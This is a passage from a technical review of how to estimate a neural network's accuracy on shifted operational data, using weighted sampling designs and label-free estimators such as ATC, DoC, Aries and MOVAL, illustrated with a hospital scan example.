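| Adversarial, LeNet-5 | 50.06% | 107.0 | 35.7 | 36.44 |
| Label shift, LeNet-5 | 98.97% | 33.75 | 26.0 | 25.43 |
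| Natural shift, LeNet-5 | 92.76% | 55.75 | 37.4 | 35.34 |

The two columns of errors differ by at most about 2 points. An exact match is not expected, because the failure counts are averages over four budgets.

Errors this large would also be very hard to explain if the estimates had included the weights. DeepEST's random draws limit its variance to about five times that of random sampling, even with a useless proxy. For LeNet-1, that would mean an average error of about 4 points, not 25.

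The steering results fit the same explanation. On those networks, DeepEST's samples contained about as many large errors as random samples (38.9 against 38.3 on average). Leaving out the weights does little harm in that case, and DeepEST's estimates were almost as good as those from random selection.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that DeepEST estimates accuracy badly because it selects too many mispredicted inputs, which makes its sample unrepresentative. They are right about the sample, but the weights are meant to correct for this. Judging from the published numbers, the comparison probably left the weights out, though checking the code could confirm or refute this. If the weights were left out, the comparison shows how much worse an estimate can be when a tester selects suspected failures and then takes a plain average, not that DeepEST is a bad estimator.

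Using more labels barely reduced DeepEST's error when Zhang and colleagues repeated one film-review setting with 500 to 1,000 labels instead of 50 to 200. DeepEST's error fell from 24.17 points to 22.28, while that of random selection fell from 4.12 to 1.29.

### CES on adversarial data and under label shift

CES is designed to use a plain average, so the missing weights do not affect its results. It was less accurate than random sampling in all eight steering settings, including the four without any shift. This conflicts with experiments by Li and colleagues, in which CES needed about half as many labels as random sampling on similar steering networks. The two studies define accuracy slightly differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

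CES performed worst on adversarial data. Its estimates were off by 22.19 points on the adversarial digits and 40.44 on the adversarial road images, compared with 3.96 and 4.04 for random selection. Its samples of road images contained an average of 91 large steering errors across thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees, compared with 56 in random samples.

This looks like the bias towards rare activations described earlier. If adversarial images push neurons to unusual values, CES will select too many of these images and underestimate the accuracy. A hospital is unlikely to face deliberate attacks, but a faulty scanner could also produce images that cause unusual activations.

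Under label shift, CES gave the best estimates for classifiers, with an average error of 1.06 points against 1.59 for random selection. CES matches the pool's activations, which should help here because it also tends to match the mix of predicted classes. But the average covers only three settings, and most of the difference comes from the film reviews (1.24 against 2.42). With the same network, the difference was even larger on reviews without any shift (1.75 against 4.12).

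Luck probably explains part of that lead. The sampling formula predicts an average error of about 2.6 points for random selection on the ordinary reviews, well below the reported 4.12. Zhang and colleagues also tried a second label shift on the digits, with many nines and few zeros, where random selection did slightly better than CES (1.28 against 1.42). The evidence that CES has a special advantage under label shift is therefore weak.

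### Weighted designs on models for code

In their 2026 replication, Asgari and colleagues included the estimators that correct for uneven selection. They tested 17 language models, each fine-tuned by other developers to detect vulnerable code, clones (pairs of programs that do the same thing), or technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain). The models' accuracy ranged from 42% to 99%.

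Asgari and colleagues combined 12 sampling designs with seven proxies and added simple random sampling as a baseline. The proxies were LSA, DSA, MDSA and four measures of uncertainty: confidence, entropy, DeepGini and margin (the gap between the two highest class probabilities). They repeated every combination 30 times.

Two designs new to this field, KCenterHT and D²Strat, gave the most reliable estimates. Both use stratified sampling on the proxy. KCenterHT always picks the input farthest from the existing group centres as the next centre, so extreme proxy values get groups of their own. D²Strat picks centres at random, with inputs farther from the existing centres more likely to be chosen.

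The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points with 200 labels. Each range runs from the best proxy to the worst.

| Design | Clones | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| KCenterHT | 1.9–2.3 | 2.1–3.0 | 2.8–3.3 |
| D²Strat | 2.0–2.4 | 2.2–3.2 | 3.1–3.4 |
| GBS | 1.9–3.0 | 2.4–3.5 | 3.2–3.7 |
| SUPS | 2.2–2.7 | 3.0–3.5 | 3.1–3.9 |
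| SSRS | 1.9–5.7 | 2.2–7.4 | 2.9–5.9 |
| DeepEST | 4.9–5.9 | 4.9–8.8 | 8.4–9.6 |
| RHC-S | 8.5–11.3 | 6.1–13.2 | 12.5–16.7 |

KCenterHT beat random sampling with every proxy on every task. Its variance ratio ranged from about 0.38 at best, for technical debt with DSA, to about 0.94 at worst, for vulnerabilities with MDSA. A tester who has to choose a proxy in advance should expect a ratio between these two.

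Over all designs and budgets, LSA and MDSA were the best proxies for estimating accuracy, followed by entropy, while margin and confidence ranked significantly lower. The choice of proxy affected some designs more than others. On clones, the error of SSRS was 1.9 points with DSA and 5.7 with DeepGini, while the error of KCenterHT stayed between 1.9 and 2.3 with every proxy. It therefore seems safer to choose a design that is less sensitive to the proxy than to search for the best proxy.

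Margin and confidence were the best proxies for finding failures. On vulnerabilities, DeepEST found 94.8 failures with confidence, compared with 77.0 for random sampling. It found 76.9 with LSA and 70.6 with MDSA, so the two best proxies for estimating accuracy did no better than random sampling at finding failures on this task. DSA did well on the other two tasks. On clones, RHC-S with DSA found 96.8 failures, compared with 40.6 for random sampling.

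Some of the weaker results may be due more to the software than to the sampling designs. Pivotal sampling and PPS-systematic sampling give any particular input almost the same chance of selection as each other, so they should find about the same number of failures. With confidence as the proxy on vulnerabilities, pivotal sampling found 59.7 failures and PPS-systematic sampling found 89.5. The pivotal implementation probably has a fault, and it also had errors of 12 to 33 points. The results for RHC-S call for some caution too, because in DeepSample it estimated accuracy about as well as most other designs.

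A more important limit is that Asgari and colleagues used the standard test split of each dataset. They acknowledge that real operational data may have a different distribution. A standard test split contains few inputs that LSA or MDSA would rate as very unusual, so these rankings may change when a model is run on code from a new company or in an unfamiliar style.

The earlier study of DistilBERT by Asgari and colleagues includes a mild natural shift, although they do not present it as one. They used a version that the model's developers had fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Its accuracy was 92.3% on SST-2 and 89.0% on full reviews from IMDb. On IMDb, random sampling and GBS gave slightly better estimates than the other designs, with either confidence or entropy as the proxy.

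SSRS was the least accurate design overall but found many failures. On IMDb, with confidence as the proxy, it found 79.2, compared with 21.9 for random sampling. SUPS and RHC-S both select inputs in proportion to the proxy, but with confidence on SST-2, SUPS found 85.3 failures and RHC-S found only 13.3, fewer than the 16.7 found by random sampling. These results again suggest a software problem, possibly that this version of RHC-S favoured confident predictions by mistake.

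### Inputs that mislead the proxy

A shift can also change how well a proxy tracks failures. Hu, Guo and colleagues created two kinds of image to test this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), later published in a journal as *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks* (2025).

Images were altered step by step, by changing contrast or brightness or adding blur or noise, and the versions for which the network's confidence was most misleading were kept. These were of two kinds. Some were classified correctly but with low confidence, which for digits meant that the network's two highest probabilities were within 0.01 of each other. Others were confident errors, which for most datasets meant a wrong answer with a confidence above 95%.

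Hu and colleagues added these images to five ordinary test sets and used each method to select images for labeling, equal in number to 10% of the original set. They scored each method by dividing the number of failures it found by the most it could have found with that many images.

| Ranking by | Ordinary images | With uncertain but correct images | With confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
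| Confidence | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| DSA | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Adding the uncertain images made ranking by confidence perform worse than random choice. The test was deliberately severe. There were as many added images as labels, so a method that ranks all the added images first has no labels left for real failures.

Ranking by confidence found none of the added confident errors, as expected. DSA found 9% of them, the same as random choice, so distance from the training data did not help to find them either. DSA's overall fall from 0.61 to 0.18 is harder to explain. Hu and colleagues suggest that the new images changed the distances between test and training data. But an ordinary image's DSA depends only on that image and the training data, so adding other images cannot change it. If DSA left out most of the added images, it should have found nearly as many ordinary failures as before,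 so the fall may come from the software.

These experiments rank images and label the highest ones, so they do not measure the effect on a weighted estimate. The earlier example of 1,000 scans illustrates this effect. When all 50 failures are among the 100 scans that the proxy marks, the variance ratio is 0.16. If a new scanner adds 200 scans that the proxy marks but the network gets right, the ratio rises to 0.30 because many labels now go to correct predictions. If the new scanner instead adds 50 failures that the proxy does not mark, the ratio rises to 0.98, which leaves almost no advantage over random sampling. The estimate remains unbiased in both cases.

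Hu and colleagues also examined which hidden layer CES and PACE should use, on ordinary images only. For each of ten networks and 14 budgets, they recorded whether CES, PACE or random selection came closest to the true accuracy:

| Layer for CES and PACE | CES closest | PACE closest | Random closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 49% | 3% | 49% |
| Second to last | 44% | 19% | 38% |
| Third to last | 34% | 26% | 39% |

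No layer was best for all networks. On one traffic-sign network, random selection gave the closest estimate 86% of the time when the other methods used the third-to-last layer. Even with the last hidden layer, which Li and colleagues used, CES gave the closest estimate no more often than random selection. If CES halved the variance, its estimate should be closer than random selection's in about 61% of single comparisons. A hospital would need labels to choose the best layer for its own network, and using them would reduce any saving in labels.

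### Random sampling as a baseline

Random selection did well in these studies partly because its error is predictable. For the budgets that Zhang and colleagues used, the sampling formula gives an average error of about 2.2 points over the 22 classification settings. The reported errors were 1.97 points for random selection and 2.16 and 2.19 for the two diversity methods, all close to what random sampling should give. These results show no sign that choosing a diverse set improves the estimate.

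The results on code models suggest that testers can do better than random sampling by grouping inputs and weighting the groups correctly. But the gain was often small, and Asgari and colleagues measured it without deliberately shifting the data. Zhang and colleagues tested on shifted data but apparently left out DeepEST's weights and did not test the other DeepSample designs. The effect of weighted designs on precision therefore remains largely untested on strongly shifted data.

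Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods hardly depends on the kind of shift. For random selection, this is because shift affects precision only by changing the network's accuracy θ, since the variance is θ(1−θ)/n whatever causes the errors. On the adversarial digits, where accuracy was 50.06%, the formula predicts an average error of 3.9 points, and the reported error was 3.96. Shift can affect the precision of CES in other ways, as its errors on adversarial data show.

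This robustness depends on the shifted inputs already being in the pool, as they were in all of these settings. LeNet-5 correctly classified 98.68% of the ordinary digits but only 50.06% of the pool that was half adversarial. If a tester had sampled the ordinary pool before the adversarial digits arrived, the estimate would have been about 49 percentage points too high, no matter how many digits the tester had labeled.

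## Estimating accuracy without operational labels

A hospital that cannot label even 50 scans has to estimate accuracy from the provider's reference set and its own unlabelled pool. Every label-free estimator relies on a relationship between the network's behaviour and its accuracy, such as the usual gap between confidence and accuracy. The estimate is right if that relationship also holds at the hospital, but the hospital cannot check this without labels.

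### Average confidence and difference of confidences

For a pool of N scans with confidences c(xᵢ), the average-confidence estimate is:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ c(xᵢ)

This works if the network is calibrated on the hospital's scans, meaning that it is right on 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. Even without full calibration, the estimate of overall accuracy is correct if average confidence equals overall accuracy. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that average confidence overestimated the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet when they were used on images that differed from the training data, such as sketches.

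Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the network's class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The tester chooses the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on the reference set, so the correction works only if the same constant also suits the hospital's scans.

Guillory and colleagues proposed using the change in confidence instead. Their estimator, difference of confidences (DoC), starts from the accuracy on the reference set, a_ref, and subtracts the fall in average confidence between the reference set (c̄_ref) and the operational dataset (c̄_op):

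θ̂ = a_ref − (c̄_ref − c̄_op)

Suppose the network has 96% accuracy and 98% average confidence on the reference set, and 93% average confidence at the hospital. Average confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 93%, while DoC subtracts the 5-point drop in confidence from the reference accuracy and gives 91%. If the true accuracy is 88%, both estimates are too high, but DoC is closer because it allows for the 2 points of overconfidence on the reference set. DoC would be exact if overconfidence stayed the same, but here it grew from 2 points to 5, so the DoC estimate is 3 points too high.

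Guillory and colleagues also used artificially altered images with known labels to fit a line that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. On photographs with natural shifts, this line had about 46% less error than the other methods they tried. Lines based on common measures of distance between datasets did worse on these photographs than plain average confidence. But fitting any such line requires labelled data from several shifts, which a hospital may not have.

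### A threshold fitted on the reference set

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which takes two steps:

1. On the reference set, find the threshold t for which the share of inputs with confidence below t equals the network's error rate.
2. Estimate operational accuracy as the share of inputs in the pool with confidence of at least t.

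If the network is wrong on 40 of 1,000 reference scans, t lies just above the 40th lowest confidence. If t is 0.82 and 10% of the hospital's scans have a confidence below it, the estimated accuracy is 90%.

The 40 least confident scans need not be the 40 that the network gets wrong. ATC only needs the two numbers to match, so confident errors have to balance uncertain predictions that turn out to be correct. They balance on the reference set because of how the tester chose t. In operation, the error of the estimate is:

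θ̂ − θ = P(confident but wrong) − P(uncertain but correct)

If the network is confident but wrong on 7% of the hospital's scans, and uncertain but correct on 5%, the estimate of 90% is 2 points too high. Mispredictions near the training data increase the first percentage, and correct predictions far from it may increase the second.

In tests by Garg and colleagues on images and text, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

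### Agreement between networks

Another approach compares the predictions of separately trained networks. Jiang and colleagues observed that, on data from the training source, the rate at which such networks disagree closely tracks their error rate. The simplest estimator based on this observation, given in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023), estimates accuracy as the share of operational inputs on which the networks agree.

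For two networks, the error in estimating the accuracy of the first is:

θ̂ − θ = P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(only the first is right)

With two classes and two equally accurate networks, the estimate is right only if the networks share exactly half of their errors. Suppose each is right on 88% of the hospital's scans, and they share three quarters of their errors. They then agree on 94% of scans, so the estimate is 6 points too high. Networks trained on the same data probably have many of the same weaknesses, so an unfamiliar kind of scan could easily cause both to make the same errors.

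*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a version that doesn't need agreement to equal accuracy. The tester takes many networks and plots each pair's agreement on operational data against its agreement on the reference set. If the points fall on a straight line, the networks' accuracies usually fall on almost the same line. The tester can therefore fit the line without operational labels and use it to estimate a network's operational accuracy from its reference accuracy. For example, if agreement at the hospital is 1.5 times reference agreement minus 54 percentage points, a network with 96% reference accuracy should be about 90% accurate there.

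The method assumes that accuracy and agreement change together. The tester can check whether the agreement points form a line, and should distrust the method if they do not. However, a clear line does not prove that accuracy follows it, and *Agreement-on-the-Line* does not present the pattern as universal. The method also needs several networks, which would be difficult to obtain for a hospital whose provider keeps the training data private.

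### Aries

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Aries*, based an estimator on how stable each prediction is. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. Developers normally stop using dropout once training ends, but here the tester leaves it on:

1. Run every input in the reference set and the pool through the network 50 times, each time with a different random selection of neurons switched off.
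2. For each input, find the label that the network predicts most often and the share of the 50 runs in which it appears.
3. Sort the inputs into buckets by this share. With 50 buckets, each one holds inputs with the same count, such as 43 out of 50.
4. Measure the network's accuracy in each bucket on the reference set, and average these accuracies using the pool's bucket shares as weights.
5. Make a second estimate from the most stable bucket, where all 50 runs gave the same label. Divide its share of the pool by its share of the reference set, and multiply by the reference accuracy.
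6. Average the two estimates.

Step 4 transfers accuracies between bins as described earlier, but bins the inputs by stability instead of distance from the training data. Its estimate is correct if the accuracy at each level of stability stays the same. The estimate from step 5 is correct if accuracy changes in proportion to the share of highly stable inputs.

Here is an example with three buckets:

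| Bucket | Reference accuracy | Reference scans | Hospital scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least stable | 60% | 200 | 300 |
| Middle | 70% | 300 | 400 |
| Most stable | 80% | 400 | 500 |

The first estimate is (300 × 60% + 400 × 70% + 500 × 80%) / 1,200 = 71.7%. For the second, the most stable bucket holds 41.7% of the hospital's scans and 44.4% of the reference scans, a ratio of 0.9375. The reference accuracy is 72.2%, so the second estimate is 0.9375 × 72.2% = 67.7%. The final estimate is the average of the two, 69.7%.

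These bucket sizes and accuracies come from an example by Hu and colleagues, but their calculation does not follow their own algorithm. They weight the buckets by the reference sizes, so their first estimate, 72.2%, is the reference accuracy and would be the same for any new data.

### Two errors that cancel

Hu and colleagues tested Aries on two networks for CIFAR-10 and two for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They used 13 image transformations, including fog, blur and changes in brightness. Over the 52 combinations, the final estimate was off by between 0.03 and 2.60 percentage points. The table shows the average errors, in points:

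| Network | True accuracy | Bucket estimate | Stable-share estimate | Aries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 2.32 | 1.68 | 0.50 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 0.95 | 2.62 | 0.87 |
| ResNet101, Tiny-ImageNet | 57.5% | 7.09 | 7.17 | 0.27 |
| DenseNet121, Tiny-ImageNet | 49.4% | 8.83 | 7.43 | 0.79 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, each of the two estimates was off by 7 to 9 points on average, but their average was off by less than 1 point. The bucket estimate was too high in 48 of the 52 cases, and the stable-share estimate was too low in 48, so their errors mostly cancelled.

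The bucket estimate is too high when the network makes more errors among its stable predictions than it did on the reference set. For VGG16, accuracy in the most stable bucket fell from 99.57% on the original images to 95.10% on the brightened ones. That bucket held about 80% of the images, so the drop alone should have made the estimate about 3.5 points too high. The estimate's reported error on brightened images was only 0.01 points, so the less stable predictions must have been more accurate than on the original images, by enough to offset the drop.

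The stable-share estimate tends to be too low for a different reason. It treats accuracy as proportional to the share of stable inputs, as if the network got every other input wrong. Let s be the share of inputs in the most stable bucket and a_rest the accuracy on all the others. If the accuracies inside and outside that bucket both carry over to the new data, the estimate is too low by:

a_rest × (1 − s_op / s_ref)

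If the stable share falls from 80% to 72% and the network is right on 60% of the remaining inputs, the estimate is 6 points too low. The bucket estimate is exactly right in this case, so the average of the two is 3 points too low.

The algorithm does not ensure that the two errors are equal in size, and its estimates appear to depend heavily on the default settings. Hu and colleagues recommend 50 buckets because that gave the smallest average error, 0.61 points, on these same images. The average error was 2.62 points with 10 buckets and 1.61 with 150. Increasing the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.7 raised VGG16's average error from 0.87 to 6.07 points. A hospital would need labels to find the best settings for its own network.

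The test was also easier than a move to a new hospital, because the transformed images were altered copies of the reference images and so showed the same objects in the same proportions. On these images, Aries did better in 96 of 128 comparisons with CES, PACE and random selection, which used 50 to 180 labelled inputs. The results do not show how Aries would do on new images with a different mix of objects.

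### Why no method can work for every shift

Improving the estimator cannot remove the need for an assumption about the shift. Suppose that 60% of the hospital's scans are near the training data and 40% are far from it, in a region where the reference set has no scans. Now consider two possible worlds:

| | Accuracy on near scans | Accuracy on far scans | Operational accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 98% | 95% | 96.8% |
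| World B | 98% | 40% | 74.8% |

The scans, the network and the reference set are identical in both worlds. Only the correct labels of the far scans differ. These scans look unusual because of a new machine in world A, and because local patients have an unfamiliar form of the disease in world B.

A label-free estimator uses only the network, the reference set and the unlabelled scans, so it gives the same estimate in both worlds. An estimate of 96.8% is right in world A and 22 points too high in world B. The best compromise, 85.8%, is 11 points off in both. Labelling 20 random far scans would probably distinguish the two worlds, because the network should get about 19 right in world A and about 8 in world B.

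Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. Even someone who knows the exact distributions of the reference data and the operational inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one P(y|x) in operation. If they allow two, some classifier has a different accuracy under each. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best possible classifier. Intuitively, a hospital that could estimate every classifier's accuracy could choose the most accurate one.

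The earlier experiment with swapped eights and zeros is nearly a real case of two such worlds. A reference set from the same source would have the same swapped labels, and its digits would look just like the operational ones. Average confidence, ATC, agreement and Aries would therefore probably give estimates near 99%, far above the true 79.5%.

Assuming that an input's correct label never changes would rule out that case, but we still couldn't distinguish world A from world B, because the reference set contains nothing like the far scans. Garg and colleagues therefore also assume that every kind of operational input occurs in the reference data.

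Even with that condition, the hospital has to know which kind of shift it faces. Suppose a network calls a scan malignant whenever it shows a certain shadow. In the reference set, half of the scans are malignant, and the shadow appears on 90% of malignant scans and 20% of benign ones, so the network is 85% accurate. At the hospital, only 27% of scans show the shadow. There are two simple explanations:

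- Under label shift, malignant scans have become rarer, and the shadow is as common within each class as before. The share of malignant scans must then be 10%, and the network's accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 80% = 81%.
- Under covariate shift, the shadow has become rarer but means the same as before. The network is right on 81.8% of scans with it and 88.9% of scans without it, so its accuracy is 0.27 × 81.8% + 0.73 × 88.9% = 87%.

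The unlabelled scans fit both explanations equally well. A method that is right for one is 6 points off for the other.

The theorem concerns arbitrary classifiers and shifts. Only experiments can show whether an estimator works well on the networks and shifts that are common in practice.

### Errors on corrupted images and at new sites

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence methods on networks trained on unbalanced data, which is common in medicine. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest, and the tests covered 95 kinds of artificial corruption. They also trained a network to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion and tested it on images from seven other collections.

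Their own estimator, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class that the network predicts. Networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. A single correction for all classes can get the overall average right on the reference set while leaving both errors in place. MOVAL then averages the results of three estimators. The table gives the average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points:

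| Test data | Average confidence | Temperature scaling | DoC | ATC | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 32.6 | 6.5 | 11.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 46.7 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Skin lesions, seven other collections | 20.8 | 11.0 | 15.3 | 8.3 | 3.9 |

Average confidence consistently overestimated accuracy. Temperature scaling, DoC and ATC all had larger errors on the skin lesions, where the shifts were natural, than on the corrupted photographs. MOVAL's error on the skin lesions averaged 3.9 points but varied considerably across the seven collections, with a standard deviation of 3.8. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues combined different estimators for different tasks, and a hospital would have to choose its own combination without labels.

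The hospital may care more about the network's sensitivity to malignant cases, meaning the share of them it finds, than about its overall accuracy. MOVAL's average error over the three tasks was about 16 points when estimating the sensitivity for each class, compared with 3 points when estimating accuracy. Large changes in class proportions also made accuracy harder to estimate. When the CIFAR-10 test set contained only the two rarest classes, fitting a correction for each class lowered the average error from 27.0 points to 21.7. The estimates were probably too high, because the network would confidently assign many of the rare images to common classes.

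Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend MOVAL mainly for changes of equipment or site that leave the patient population and the labelling criteria the same. A hospital that buys a network from a foreign provider may serve a different patient population. For more severe shifts, they advise labelling a small sample to check the estimate.

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to confident errors, using the network's class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. It places points, called anchors, among the scores of the reference inputs and adjusts the anchors using the reference labels. Anchors near correct predictions raise the estimated chance that a new prediction is correct, and anchors near mispredictions lower it. The accuracy estimate is the average of these chances over the pool.

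If an input's scores are far from every anchor, ALSA sets the chance of a correct prediction to one divided by the number of classes, the accuracy of random guessing. This should help when the network misclassifies most unfamiliar inputs, but it makes the estimate too low when the network still classifies most of them correctly, as in world A.

Liu and colleagues reported these average errors, in percentage points:

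| Test data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 3.63 | 2.68 | 0.75 | 3.22 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 9.46 | 7.80 | 3.85 | 6.56 |
| Amazon reviews, different subgroup | 3.70 | 2.16 | 5.90 | 0.97 |
| MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds) | 13.27 | 13.44 | 13.63 | 3.09 |
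| Office-31 (office objects in different kinds of image) | 38.67 | 34.47 | 41.55 | 7.77 |
| Scientific papers from different years | 9.06 | 3.67 | 25.31 | 1.30 |

ATC was the best of the four on ImageNetV2 and corrupted CIFAR-100, but it was off by 41.55 points on Office-31 and by 25.31 on scientific papers. ALSA was never the worst in the table, and its average error never exceeded 8 points. The errors of around 40 points on Office-31 probably came from overestimating accuracy, since confidence tends to stay high when accuracy falls sharply.

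Liu and colleagues attribute ALSA's advantage partly to information about magnitude that is lost when a network converts scores to probabilities. But ALSA compares sets of scores only by the angle between them, so it also ignores their magnitude. It treats scores of (2, 0) and (20, 0) as identical, although they correspond to confidences of 88% and almost 100%. Its advantage may come more from learning which combinations of scores go with errors, and from its low estimates for unfamiliar inputs.

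### Confidence and the spread of predictions

When inputs differ from its training data, a network may confidently assign most of them to a few classes. The distribution of predicted classes might reveal this, but average confidence does not. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures based on confidence, on dispersity (how evenly the predictions spread over the classes), or on both.

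The nuclear norm was the best measure on average. The tester puts the network's class probabilities in a matrix with one row per input and one column per class, adds up the matrix's singular values, and scales the sum to a maximum of 1. Singular values measure how strongly the rows point in different directions. For two inputs and two classes, the nuclear norm is 1.00 if the network confidently assigns the inputs to different classes, 0.71 if it confidently assigns both to the same class, and 0.50 if it gives both classes equal probability for each input.

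Deng and colleagues ran each network on many shifted test sets and used R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, to assess how closely its accuracy followed a straight line when plotted against each measure. R² averaged 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.891 for ATC and 0.863 for average confidence over all their image datasets and networks. The confidence measures were less consistent from one network to another. For a ConvNeXt network on corrupted ImageNet photographs, ATC had an R² of 0.409, compared with 0.967 for the nuclear norm.

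A measure can have a high R² and still give the wrong accuracy. For example, an estimator that is always 10 points too high has an R² of 1. The nuclear norm gives an estimate of accuracy only after the tester fits a line relating it to accuracy on labelled test sets with various shifts. For most of the other measures, lines fitted to artificial corruptions tended to underestimate accuracy on harder natural test sets.

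The nuclear norm also depends on the mix of classes. It became less reliable when the rarest class had fewer than 40% as many images as the most common one, while average confidence and DoC still tracked accuracy well. If 10% of a hospital's scans are malignant and the rest are benign, there are only 11% as many malignant scans as benign ones. A good network should then predict mostly benign, and the nuclear norm could underestimate its accuracy as a result.

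### Confident errors in particular groups

*ODP-Bench* tests the methods on a wider range of shifts. In it, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied ten methods to 1,444 trained networks and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they checked whether a method ranked the networks in the right order of accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that the order is reversed. These are some of the results:

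| Dataset | Shift | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| NICO++ | New backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| iWildCam | New camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from other hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
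| CelebA | Blond men only | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of ill women only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, the kind of shift that Hu and colleagues used to test Aries. Results on natural shifts were mixed, and all three datasets that isolated a particular group were very difficult. On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, networks that agreed more with others tended to be less accurate, so a hospital that used agreement to choose a network could have picked one of the worst.

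These correlations reflect the order of the networks, not the size of the error for any one network. They may also not be a fair test of DoC, which had a correlation of −0.75 on CheXpert. Yu and colleagues describe DoC as the difference in confidence alone. Without the reference accuracy, that difference measures the fall in a network's accuracy rather than the accuracy itself.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the failures on particular groups come from overconfidence. In CelebA's training photographs, most people with blond hair are women. Networks learn to use this correlation and then confidently classify blond men as not blond, so an accuracy estimate based on confidence is too high.

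To check whether any narrow test set would cause the same problem, they tested each category of another dataset, PACS, separately. The categories there had no such misleading association, and the five methods they tried had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, which supports their explanation. Something similar could happen at the hospital if, for example, most of the malignant training scans came from one machine and the network had learned to recognise that machine. It might then confidently classify malignant scans from other machines as benign, so its confidence would not reveal the errors.

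## Correcting label-free estimates for distant inputs and changed class proportions

Several methods are meant to correct the overestimates that ATC and other confidence-based methods give on unfamiliar inputs, or to account for changed class proportions. They differ in what they assume has stayed the same.

### A cut-off on distance

ATC counts a prediction as correct if its confidence reaches a threshold fitted on the reference set. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, also require the input to be reasonably close to the training data:

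1. Run the training inputs through the network and store their activations in the last hidden layer.
2. For each reference input, find the 25 training inputs with the closest activations and average the 25 distances.
3. Set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of these averages, so that 99% of reference inputs fall within it.
4. Calculate the same average distance for every operational input.
5. Estimate accuracy as the share of operational inputs that fall within the cut-off and also reach ATC's confidence threshold.

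A second version sets a separate cut-off for each class, because some classes form tighter clusters than others.

The check can only lower ATC's estimate. Suppose 90% of the hospital's scans reach the confidence threshold, but some of these, amounting to 8% of the pool, lie beyond the cut-off. The estimate then falls from 90% to 82%. Its error is:

θ̂ − θ = P(near, confident, wrong) − P(near, uncertain, correct) − P(far, correct)

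The first term arises because the check does not catch mispredictions on inputs near the training data. The last term arises because the check counts every far input as a misprediction, so each one the network gets right makes the estimate too low.

The two possible worlds from the impossibility argument show how much this can matter. In both, the network is right on 98% of the near scans, which make up 60% of the pool, but its accuracy on the far scans is 95% in world A and 40% in world B. Suppose ATC is exactly right about the near scans, and the network is confident on all the far ones:

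| | True accuracy | ATC | ATC with distance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 96.8% | 98.8% | 58.8% |
| World B | 74.8% | 98.8% | 58.8% |

The check reduces the error from 24 points to 16 in world B but increases it from 2 points to 38 in world A.

Roschewitz and Glocker tested the check on 13 tasks, using 259 existing networks for ImageNet and 18 or 30 networks for each of the other tasks. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points, with a separate cut-off for each class:

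| Training data and shifted data | ATC | ATC with distance check |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 1.90 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, sketches | 6.05 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides from other hospitals | 6.86 | 4.71 |
| Handwritten digits, photographed house numbers | 49.52 | 15.96 |
| PACS photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 45.98 | 26.21 |
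| iWildCam, new camera locations | 7.15 | 9.13 |

Adding the check to ATC reduced its error by a median of 30%. The median reduction was 13% when ATC also used a separate confidence threshold for each class, and 13% when the check was added to an estimate based on agreement between two networks.

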